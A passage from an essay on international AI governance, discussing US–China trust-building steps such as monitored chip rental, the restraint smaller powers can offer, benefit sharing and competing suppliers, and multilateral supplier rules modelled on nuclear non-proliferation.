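George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, recommends that the two sides begin with "something relatively easy" to build trust. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chip controls, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the advice also applies to talks about AI alone. However, agreeing to an easy step, such as swapping testing methods, is weak evidence of what a government would accept later, because one that would never accept limits on development would still be happy to swap.

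A slightly harder step would reveal more. For example, the United States could let one Chinese firm rent a fixed number of advanced chips in a third country for a year, provided the firm reported each large training run and stayed below a limit. The data centre's owner could check the reports, and the United States could end the arrangement if they were false. China would learn whether American officials would deliver as promised, and the United States would learn whether a Chinese firm would accept a limit. Neither country would lose much if the trial failed.

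### Would smaller powers be easier partners?

Most countries have almost no chance of building the most advanced AI first. In the opening example, a country with a 2% chance would lose 18 by racing, so it wouldn't race, and its exit would be worth only 2 to the leader. Such a country would readily promise not to race, but the leader would gain little from it.

Smaller powers can offer other kinds of restraint, such as refusing to pass on chips, protecting the data centres they host against theft, and requiring testing before firms deploy a model. Some have already made this kind of trade. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI firm in the United Arab Emirates that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The agreement restricted whose technology G42 used, but not how fast it developed AI.

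These countries also have their own reasons to accept. Clare and colleagues find that supporters of benefit sharing want economic growth and technological independence for poorer countries, and diplomatic influence for the countries that share. These aims can conflict, because access that the supplier can switch off gives the supplier more influence but leaves the recipient less independent. A recipient that cares most about independence will therefore ask for chips and training instead.

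The recipient can also turn to a competing supplier. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. If one supplier demands strict safety rules and another doesn't, many countries will choose the one that doesn't. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem until most of them began to require buyers to belong to non-proliferation agreements.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent is to limit who may have the technology and set rules for how they may use it. In such a system the United States and China would both be suppliers, and they could agree on the conditions for selling advanced AI to everyone else without either having to accept that it was behind.
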